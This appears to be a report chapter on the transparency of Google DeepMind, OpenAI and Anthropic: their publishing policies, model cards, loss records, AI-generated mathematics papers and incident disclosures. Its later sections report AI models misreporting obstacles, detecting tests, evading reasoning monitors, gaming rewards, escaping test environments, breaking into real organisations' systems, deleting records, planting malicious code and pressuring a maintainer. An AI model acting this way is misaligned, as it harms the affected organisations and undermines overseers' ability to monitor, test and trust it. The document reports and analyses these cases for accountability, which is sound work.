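Even Google, which publishes the most papers, publishes little about what happens after people start using a model. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* searched papers from five companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, for work on high-risk uses and effects. Google wrote more than 60% of the five companies' papers. Only about 4% of the companies' papers dealt with any of these topics. After adjusting for authorship, the search found nine papers on medicine, eight on misinformation, six on behavioural effects such as persuasion and two on copyright. None examined addiction to chatbots or users' relationships with them.

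The search terms were narrow. A paper counted as medical only if its title or abstract contained a term such as "hospital", "clinician" or "health insurance", so the search could miss a study of bad medical advice. Universities did only slightly better, at 6%, which suggests that corporate secrecy is not the whole reason. But academics have a good excuse, because the companies hold the records of how people use their products and seldom let outsiders see them.

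The same study found that Google DeepMind published far fewer generative AI papers in 2024 than in 2023. Output also dropped at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which have no commercial model like Gemini to protect, so gaps in the database may account for some of the decline. But DeepMind's output fell more, and its scientists soon offered an explanation.

### Stricter rules for publishing

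In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). They described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, intended to protect the company's lead. Nolan adds that the rules included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI.

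DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so that its teams could still contribute to the wider field. This reply is compatible with an embargo, because a lab can publish hundreds of papers a year and still delay the few that competitors most want to read.

An embargo barely changes a lab's publication count in the long run, but it delays what readers learn. If a lab that finishes ten sensitive papers a month starts holding each one for six months, its count drops for half a year and then returns to ten a month, but every result still reaches readers six months late. DeepMind's model cards for Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash are dated between 19 May and 2 September 2026. A paper on the first of these models, finished in May and held for six months, would have come out after all three of its successors.

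Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports a more serious allegation from the scientists, that the company held back research showing weaker performance by Google's own models and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's. If a lab tests its model in ten ways and publishes only the six flattering results, each paper may be accurate while the overall impression is wrong. Peer review does not help much, because reviewers see only the papers the lab submits.

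Most of the evidence comes from unnamed people, some of whom had left the company and may have had grievances. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* adds a little support, reporting that DeepMind safety researchers its author knows personally described more difficulty getting resources or permission to publish. This is also hearsay, but it concerns safety work, where competition is a weaker argument for secrecy.

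Tighter publication rules may have made it harder for DeepMind to hire and keep staff. Zeki estimates that DeepMind made 49% of all research and advanced-engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but only 18.6% three years later. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that the decline coincided with the new rules. The timing is weak evidence that the rules were responsible, because departing staff also cited rivals' pay, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they go public. A quarter of those who left DeepMind over the latest 12 months went to Anthropic, which keeps much of its research private, so freedom to publish can't have been everyone's main concern.

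### The end of the AlphaFold team

AlphaFold is the best example of DeepMind's older approach. The lab gave scientists free access to a database of more than 200 million predicted protein structures, and over two million researchers in 190 countries have used the system. Yet the AlphaFold2 paper would count as only one publication. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, whose start-up Iris.ai builds AI tools for science, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing such work so readily under the new rules.

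In 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had broken up its AlphaFold team (summarised in The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*). According to the report, most of the original authors had moved to other projects over the previous year, including work on Gemini, enzyme design and fusion, and nearly a quarter of DeepMind's full-time authors had left the company. Zeki counts more departures, with 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors gone. The difference may be because the newspaper counted only full-time DeepMind staff and looked at more than one AlphaFold paper.

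Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's AI for Science team, told the newspaper that the lab had spent nine years organising its research around "grand challenges", each with a concrete goal, and that "the strategy has evolved". DeepMind now also builds Gemini-based systems meant to help scientists in many fields and eventually automate some of their work.

Breaking up the AlphaFold team does not undo DeepMind's earlier releases. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed* reported that the database and prediction server were still available. In 2024, DeepMind had also released code for running AlphaFold3 and let academic researchers use the model's weights. Independent groups have since built their own versions. John Moult, who co-founded the competition that AlphaFold2 dominated in 2020, doubted that the break-up would slow their work.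 Debora Marks of Harvard Medical School said she would have done the same, since DeepMind had finished what it set out to do.

Their argument is convincing for protein structures, but less so for the next discovery of similar value. Hassabis's decision to make AlphaFold free reportedly caused friction inside Google because the project earned little direct revenue, and in August 2026 he gave up day-to-day control of the lab. A system built around Gemini would also be harder to give away, because Gemini's weights are part of Google's main AI product.

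### Model cards, late and then longer

Readers who want test results for a particular Gemini model depend mainly on its model card, Google's name for a system card. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. The company had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about how it assessed their risks. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the model had been tested before release and that more documentation was coming. British lawmakers later accused the company of a "breach of trust" over the delay, Fortune reported.

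Google published a card for the preview version and updated it on 9 May. Google described the training data only in general terms, as a "large-scale, diverse collection" of web documents, code, images, audio and video. It promised a full technical report once the model became generally available. That report eventually appeared on a preprint server, so a publication count could include it. The same count would omit the card, even though the card reached users sooner.

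Later cards improved, at least for the larger models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that it contains "more essential information" than previous cards, including on training data and intended uses. Information on Google's smaller, faster Flash models is harder to find. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, the card for the September 2026 model, refers readers to the 3.7 Flash card for more on known limitations. *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers them to the 3.6 Flash card, and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* refers them to the 3.5 Flash card.

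Referring back to earlier cards makes changes hard to spot. All three cards state, in the same words, that Google has "recently strengthened" its protections against severe risks, so readers can't tell whether it did so once or three times. The 3.8 card's paragraph on acceptable use still names the previous model. Referring back does save repetition when a new model differs little from the last, and the 3.6 card includes some new safety results.

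Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Google DeepMind's flagship model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September and said that it would roll out soon. *Model cards*, the lab's public index, dates the model's card to 13 October 2026. Dragan and Popa (2026) set out the company's approach to the model's safety the same day, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The only newer Gemini entry in the index was for Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, on 5 November. If Gemini 4 Argon's general release came no earlier than 13 October, Google handled the timing of the card much better than with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

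Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives details that a short card cannot. It covers safeguards that Google builds in during training, safeguards that operate while the model is answering, and the monitoring of accounts after launch. It also has a section on AI control, which is work on containing models with unintended aims. Delaney and colleagues had found no papers on AI control by mid-2024.

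The report also assesses whether Argon could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The weapons assessment takes about ten pages. It describes how an attacker might use the model, compares the model's abilities with the danger thresholds in Google's safety policy, and covers tests by independent testers. Another part considers whether Argon recognised that it was being tested or deliberately did badly. The outside testers matter a great deal because most readers can't repeat these tests, some of which would be dangerous to publish in full.

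Google launched four Gemini 4 models, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), but the November index had a separate card only for Argon, so Argon may not be typical of the family. The others may have had cards elsewhere or received them later.

### Does AI speed up DeepMind's own research?

Some of the most important information about a frontier developer concerns its internal work, including how much AI speeds up its research. If that speedup is large, regulators and the public may have much less time to respond to new dangers. In October 2026, DeepMind said it had seen no significant acceleration in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

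DeepMind's two main pieces of evidence were that its internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate and that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Argon had scored above the trend, but the lab attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

This was a useful disclosure, with figures that other developers could also report. But a person who corrects one line and a person who designs the whole change both count as contributing, so the 88% could stay high while AI took over most of the work. It also measures only code, and progress also depends on choosing experiments and interpreting their results.

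Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over running the lab from Hassabis in August, had a different emphasis in an interview that The News International reported on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in DeepMind's growing capabilities and faster release schedule. The article uses the term fairly loosely, to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

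The two accounts can be reconciled. AI might do a lot of useful work while progress continues at its old rate, if each gain has become harder. DeepMind's progress may also have picked up in the weeks between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have been more enthusiastic in an interview than the lab was in October. To decide between these explanations, outsiders would need the index's scores for each model, the tests behind them, and some measure of how much work humans did in that 88% of code changes.

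## OpenAI: a sparse technical report, a public loss record and 700 mathematics papers

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI said it published most of its AI research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in the future. It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. A year later it cited safety when it initially held back its language model GPT-2. In 2023 OpenAI gave competition as a reason for publishing less, which the charter had not done.

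### What OpenAI left out of its GPT-4 report

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, with a long account of its abilities, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). In a short section of the report, OpenAI states that it withheld the model's size and other details of its architecture, the hardware, the computing power used in training, how it built the dataset, and the training method. It gave "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons.

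Competition could explain every item on that list, while safety explains some better than others. Details of the training method might help someone build a dangerous model, but a description of the training data would mainly have helped copyright holders and people studying bias.

The company still disclosed a good deal:

- GPT-4 is a transformer. OpenAI trained it on public and licensed data to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), then adjusted it using human feedback.
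- It scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. OpenAI also published weak results, including a rating in the bottom 5% of competitors on the programming site Codeforces.
- Some test questions had leaked into the training data. OpenAI removed these questions from a second run of each exam and reported the lower score. It also admitted that it had accidentally trained on parts of a benchmark called BIG-bench, and dropped that benchmark from its results.
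- A system card described risks such as disinformation and cyberattacks, and what the company had done about them.
- OpenAI released the code of its testing framework, Evals.

The company also showed that it could predict some of GPT-4's results from training runs that used no more than a thousandth of the computing power. It fitted this equation to smaller models:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

L is the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, and C is the computing power used in training. The exponent b is negative, so the loss falls as C grows, but it never falls below c. The equation predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately. But OpenAI set GPT-4's computing power to 1 on the published chart and expressed all other amounts of computing power as fractions of it, so readers could see the shape of the curve but not how much computing power GPT-4 used.

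The GPT-4 technical report counts as one preprint in a publication count, although outsiders could repeat only part of the work. Anyone with access to GPT-4 could repeat the exams, but repeating the prediction required the training data and method, which OpenAI had not published. OpenAI promised to give more technical details to selected third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

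### A record of how fast the models improve

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the company's record of pretraining loss since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, 2026). Developers usually keep such records private. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the resulting model, called a base model, to follow instructions and solve problems.

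Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do the same for every token in a long text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e^loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

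OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures, which the table below converts. The last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities.

| Model or range | Loss | Perplexity | Average probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
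| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

The step from 40% to 47% covers most of the progress from GPT-4 to a model that could solve famous open problems, though such differences look small. Further training of the base model also contributed, but the loss does not measure its effect.

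Two days after the post, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published an analysis of the data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). It fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and less than one at the later rate.

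Under the usual equation for loss, however, a company that expands its computing power at a steady rate should see its loss fall more slowly each year. Suppose a model's loss is 0.40 above the floor c, and each tenfold increase in computing power removes a tenth of the remaining gap. The first increase cuts the loss by 0.040, the second by 0.036 and the third by 0.032. A sevenfold speed-up means that OpenAI began adding computing power much faster, found better methods or data, or fixed something that had been holding it back.

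A commenter on the forum LessWrong favours the last of these. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep line reflects a company catching up and may soon flatten. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but argues that METR should have treated it as the default explanation. The record fits this explanation fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that base models improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while OpenAI's products improved greatly through later stages of training.

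### What outsiders could not check

To choose between these explanations, outsiders would need to know how much computing power each model took. They could then work out how much of the recent gain came from using more computing power and how much from better methods. Raschka called the post "great and rare transparency" but wanted the same chart with computing power on the horizontal axis. The 2026 chart plots loss against dates. OpenAI had published loss against computing power in 2023, but without the units.

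Outsiders also can't measure the losses, because the test text is OpenAI's private code and the company sells finished models, not the base models on the chart. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worried the curve's shape was a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges having only a small amount of code for the test.

Another possible problem is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz is concerned that the chart may not correct for this. Suppose one model splits a file into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, for a total of 900. Another splits it into 900 longer tokens with an average loss of 0.95, for a total of 855. The second model predicts the file better even though its average loss is higher. *The weighted perplexity benchmark* proposes correcting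 for this by dividing each model's total loss by the same number of tokens. Without such a correction, progress after GPT-4 could look slower than it was. A missing correction would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

Even an exact loss would miss part of a model's ability, because it covers only the first stage of training. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tested how much this matters using models with released weights. Among models with the same base loss, scores on a general index of ability still rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier. The result was about the same for code and web pages as test text. Ivanov was unsure whether it applied to closed models like OpenAI's, because outsiders can't run the test on them.

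Another puzzle came up in December, because loss had broken its earlier trend but two indexes of general ability had not. METR hypothesized that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR published the hypothesis in a research note that had less review than its usual reports.

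Pachocki wrote that publishing the figures gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. He wants developers to agree on limits for loss and not to pass each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. The post also advertised OpenAI's progress to investors and recruits, so safety may not have been the only motive. The post prompted Anthropic to publish its own loss curve twelve days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where Kaplan (2026) remarked that labs rarely share such data.

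### The mathematics papers

OpenAI's largest release of papers came from a model that nobody outside the company could use. In August 2026 it had published solutions to ten open problems, with proofs that a computer could check. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each solution but did not say how many problems it had spent as much on and failed to solve. Howlett reported in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that experts accused OpenAI of research misconduct over the release.

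OpenAI began training its next model on 28 August. By 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems, and more than 100 other long-standing problems. Before releasing the results, the company announced that it had them and asked mathematicians for advice on how to release them.

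OpenAI approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board, but they instead set up an independent, unpaid group, AGMAI, whose nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. The group published its advice in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) after a survey that drew more than 600 replies. A week later, on 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems.

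The company followed some of the advice, as OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and later reporting show:

| What the mathematicians asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| The prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Published both for ten results |
| The time and cost of each result | Gave an average equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use |
| Computer-checkable proofs as far as possible | Provided them for the main results of about 42% of the manuscripts |
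| The number of similar problems the model failed to solve | Said it had tried about 4,000 problems |
| An archive that no AI company controls | Used its own repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and said it was exploring alternatives |
| An end to testing advanced mathematics on private models | Refused |

OpenAI defended the refusal by arguing that such tests help it develop tools for scientists sooner. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that some mathematicians questioned whether they could build on the findings without access to the model.

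### How mathematicians checked the proofs

Readers can check proofs without access to the model, unlike most of what an AI company discloses. Many of OpenAI's proofs are written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. A proof that passes establishes the statement written in Lean, but people still have to confirm that the statement matches the original problem. A small mistake in a definition could turn a hard problem into an easy one.

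*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a case where this is fairly simple. A 199-page paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Lean statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition from a shared library, which leaves little room for error. Outsiders also reran the check. But as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements across the whole release matched the original problems.

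Humans had to check the other manuscripts. OpenAI warned in the repository that results without a Lean proof might contain errors, as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*. By 8 October the company had removed three papers over a sign error and revised more than a dozen, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). Leech and colleagues consider this many repairs normal for advanced mathematics. OpenAI kept a public history of the changes.

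Mathematicians responded with awe and anger. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had thought of the zeta function result as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two unrelated problems and called the solutions deeply creative. Henry Wilton thought the papers "vary wildly in quality" and expected checking them to take months. He accused OpenAI of washing away the mathematical community's structures for financial gain, and objected that it had named no authors and submitted nothing to journals.

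Wilton also complained that OpenAI had not shared its failure rates. The company had in fact given the number of problems it tried, which allows a rough estimate:

372 ÷ 4,000 ≈ 9.3%

OpenAI considered about 234 of the 372 problems (63%) fully solved, so the rate for complete solutions is closer to 6%. That is remarkable for problems that had defeated specialists, but Leech and colleagues point out that it is well below the 45% in an earlier company announcement. The total number of attempts was therefore one of the most useful figures in the release. A breakdown by field or difficulty would have been even more useful, since a model that solves 30% of problems in one field and almost none in another could have the same average.

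Later that month, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard to discuss how their field should adapt. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proofs supplement ordinary mathematical practice and that universities change what they reward.

### What 722 papers do to a publication count

The release contains 722 papers, more than eleven times the 64 OpenAI papers in one count covering the five years to March 2025, and more than a third of the 2,077 publications that Ioannidis and his co-authors found for all 317 AI unicorns. They would probably count none of these papers if they repeated their study with the same rules, because OpenAI put them on GitHub and not in a journal or on a preprint server. If OpenAI had uploaded the same files to a preprint server, its total could have risen by that many in a day in a count that doesn't require named authors.

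Counting papers also exaggerates the number of findings, because the 722 papers cover 372 problems, an average of nearly two papers per problem. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. At that price, a company with a strong enough model can publish many papers without disclosing anything new about how the model works.

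The papers show what kinds of proof the model can find and, together with the figures on attempts and computing, give a rough idea of its reliability and cost. But they don't describe its training data or how it behaves when a user gives it access to a company's files. Readers have to look for that in system cards.

### The GPT-6.2 Astra system card

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its flagship model, in mid-November 2026. The announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. A user who isn't told may rely on a result the model could not properly produce. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduced these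 omissions.

The system card contains a more serious admission, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in a review. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when OpenAI was testing it, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The good results are therefore less reassuring, because a model that detects a test may behave better there than in ordinary use. OpenAI's staff also can't rely as much on reading the model's reasoning to find out whether it does.

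These findings could put off customers and attract regulators, so they are more credible than praise from OpenAI would be. Outsiders can check the first one fairly easily by giving the model a task with a missing file and seeing whether it mentions the problem. The findings about monitors are much harder to test, because OpenAI normally shows users only summaries of its models' reasoning. The system card probably matters more to the model's users than any of the mathematics.

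### The dispute over economic research

OpenAI has been less forthcoming about AI's effect on jobs, according to some of its former staff. In December 2025 Wired reported, citing four people close to the situation, that the company had become reluctant to release research showing that AI could harm the economy. At least two members of its economic research team had left in the preceding months, partly for this reason. One of them, the economist Tom Cunningham, described in a parting message to colleagues a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. He later joined METR, where he contributed to its analysis of OpenAI's loss record.

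OpenAI rejected the accusation. A spokesperson told Wired that the team's rigorous work helped the public understand AI's effects on the economy, including possible disruption, and that the company had expanded the team's scope. After the departures, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff in a message that the company should not avoid hard subjects. He argued that because OpenAI puts AI into the world, it should build solutions as well as publish research on the problems.

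The dispute is about which findings OpenAI releases, since the company was still publishing research. In September 2025, the month Cunningham left, it released a large study he had co-written on how people use ChatGPT. OpenAI researchers had also helped write a 2023 paper estimating that language models could affect at least half the tasks of about 19% of American workers.

A named economist described selective publication as a problem in writing when he left OpenAI, so the evidence for it is more than rumour. But most of Wired's sources were anonymous, and the public has not seen the studies that OpenAI allegedly discouraged. Some may have been weak or never got past the proposal stage. Medical researchers address a similar problem by registering trials before they know the results, so that others can tell when a trial goes unpublished. OpenAI could do the same for its economic research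 without revealing anything about how it trains its models.

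## Anthropic: safety research on its own website, and reports on its own failures

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, makes the Claude models. Under a written rule, it publishes safety research and generally keeps back work that makes models more capable. Between July and October 2026 it published four reports about Claude models that had acted against real people and computer systems during tests, and then a prospectus for investors.

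### What Anthropic shares and what it keeps

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's research into three areas. "Capabilities" research makes models more efficient or better at all kinds of tasks. "Alignment capabilities" research looks for ways to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. "Alignment science" checks whether those methods work and where they fail. Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also held back the first version of Claude, which it trained in spring 2022 and used for safety research. It released Claude once the gap between it and publicly available models had narrowed.

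Anthropic still had the post on its website in 2026. Its more recent commitments concern what it will publish rather than what it will withhold. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic publishes safety goals, partly to make its own departments coordinate and partly in the hope that other developers will publish theirs. In September 2026 it promised to report regularly on what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. The loss curve it published in November is harder to reconcile with the 2023 rule, because it shows rivals how fast Anthropic's models are improving, though not how Anthropic improved them.

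The rule is difficult to apply because some safety methods also make models more useful. Training on human feedback, which helped make OpenAI's products popular, also makes a model less likely to produce harmful answers. In 2023, Anthropic acknowledged that people often debated whether developing this method was safety research, and argued that it was. Another company could reasonably have called it capabilities research and kept it secret. Anthropic makes these decisions alone, and outsiders see only the work it decides to share.

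A rule against speeding up the field also stops competitors from copying Anthropic's best ideas. As with OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4, outsiders can't tell whether safety or competition motivated a given decision. In the note *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, Matuschak complains that the 2023 post never discusses the incentives of the company, its funders or its staff, all of whom stand to gain from moving faster.

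Anthropic's record counts somewhat in its favour. It published Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and corrects its own answers using a written list of principles, even though it thinks such methods are often economically valuable. A company that used safety purely as an excuse for secrecy would probably have kept the method secret. Anthropic could make its rule easier to test by publishing how many projects it withholds each year and a broad reason for each.

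### Research outside the journals

Anthropic publishes most of the research it shares on its own websites. Much of its interpretability work appears on Transformer Circuits and much of its alignment work on the Alignment Science Blog. In summer 2026, for example, it used the blog to report simulations in which it looked for harmful behaviour by AI agents from six developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. Some of Anthropic's research also comes out as preprints, but little appears in journals, so counts of its papers depend heavily on whether they include websites.

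A company that publishes its own work can correct it quickly. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists the corrections it made after release. One concerns material that had actually come from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Another updates the findings of Eleos AI Research, an outside group, to match the latest version of its report. Referees often miss errors of this kind.

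The main problem with some of Anthropic's research is that only Anthropic can repeat it, and peer review would not solve that. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic published on 31 August 2026, describes an experiment with reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives a score. The researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 practice environments in which it could get a high score by cheating. In later simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own scoring. Anthropic's ordinary models did not misbehave to the same degree. The company concluded that a lot of cheating during training can make a model willing to do harm to finish a task. A referee could have asked for more comparisons, but could not have repeated the experiment without the 80 environments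 and the model.

### Claude models in other people's systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. In these tests, developers give a model a fictional scenario and ask it to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data.

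Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July 2026. The company had searched 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude reached the internet and then gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner had left the connection open.

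Anthropic published only a week after it started looking, but the earliest of these incidents dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then hadn't detected anything. They might never have known without the search, which Anthropic might not have done if OpenAI had said nothing.

The July report also served partly as advertising. It ends with four contrasts between Anthropic's incidents and OpenAI's, nearly all flattering to Anthropic. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asked whether the disclosure was a real worry or marketing, and its analyst Chirag Mehta paraphrased the company's message as "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." That seems too cynical, since few customers want a supplier whose product breaks into other people's computers. Still, two of the contrasts did not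 hold up well. In these, Anthropic said that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, and that its newest model stopped when it realised it was in a real system.

By 31 August the company was blaming both its security and its models. It called the incidents "a failure of operational security" and named two alignment problems. It also revealed a good deal about what had gone wrong in training:

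- In February it had thrown away three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began gaming its rewards.
- In some runs it had accidentally trained on the model's private reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is thinking.
- In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, and during that time flagged more than 10% of them for problems.
- Some staff had dismissed correct warnings about faulty environments as false alarms.

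Outsiders could not have discovered any of this by testing Claude. The details describe mistakes rather than how to build a better model, so they are of limited use to a rival, and Anthropic could publish them without breaking its own rule.

On 9 September, Anthropic published a much longer analysis and withdrew its main explanation from July.

| | 30 July report | 9 September report |
|---|---|---|
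| Incidents | Three, the earliest in April | Four, the earliest in January |
| Explanation | Closer to an operational failure, in which models mistook real targets for simulated ones | Biased reasoning and recklessness by the models |
| The model that stopped | A sign that newer models may respond better | Possibly luck, since the model usually carried on when researchers reran it |
| Claude Opus 4.7's attack | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | Downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |

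Anthropic had missed the fourth incident because its first search, which used an AI agent, overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, which had agreed to investigate. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Relying on Claude to look for its own misconduct is an obvious weakness, although it is reassuring that it found all the known cases again.

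### How the July explanation fell apart

Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos 5 illustrates what a company loses and keeps by publishing without peer review. In the most worrying of the four incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public software repository, and real systems installed it. Its written reasoning repeatedly described its environment as a simulation, and in July Anthropic largely took this at face value.

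For the September analysis, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, after editing the evidence it had seen. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual results from the incident to fresh copies of the model, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Mythos 5 had apparently been interpreting evidence in whatever way let it continue.

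Anthropic conceded that Claude's statements alone did not justify such strong claims about what it believed. A competent referee would probably have raised this objection in July, but other developers needed to check their own tests at once, without waiting for peer review. Anthropic took six weeks to issue its correction, which is faster than most journals. It also admitted that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

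A referee can't give readers independent access to the evidence either. Anthropic has released the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, one of the seven runs involved in the four incidents. In July it said it could not yet release more because it had to protect the affected organisations. METR gets far more, including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interviews with employees, who may share confidential information. Other outsiders will have to rely on what METR reports. METR's initial agreement with Anthropic lasts eight weeks, and both sides must agree to extend it.

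### The UK institute's own incident

Mythos 5 caused a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm.

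AISI accepted part of the blame. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse, as was then its normal practice. It had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran. Some prompts also contained errors that led the model to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended limits.

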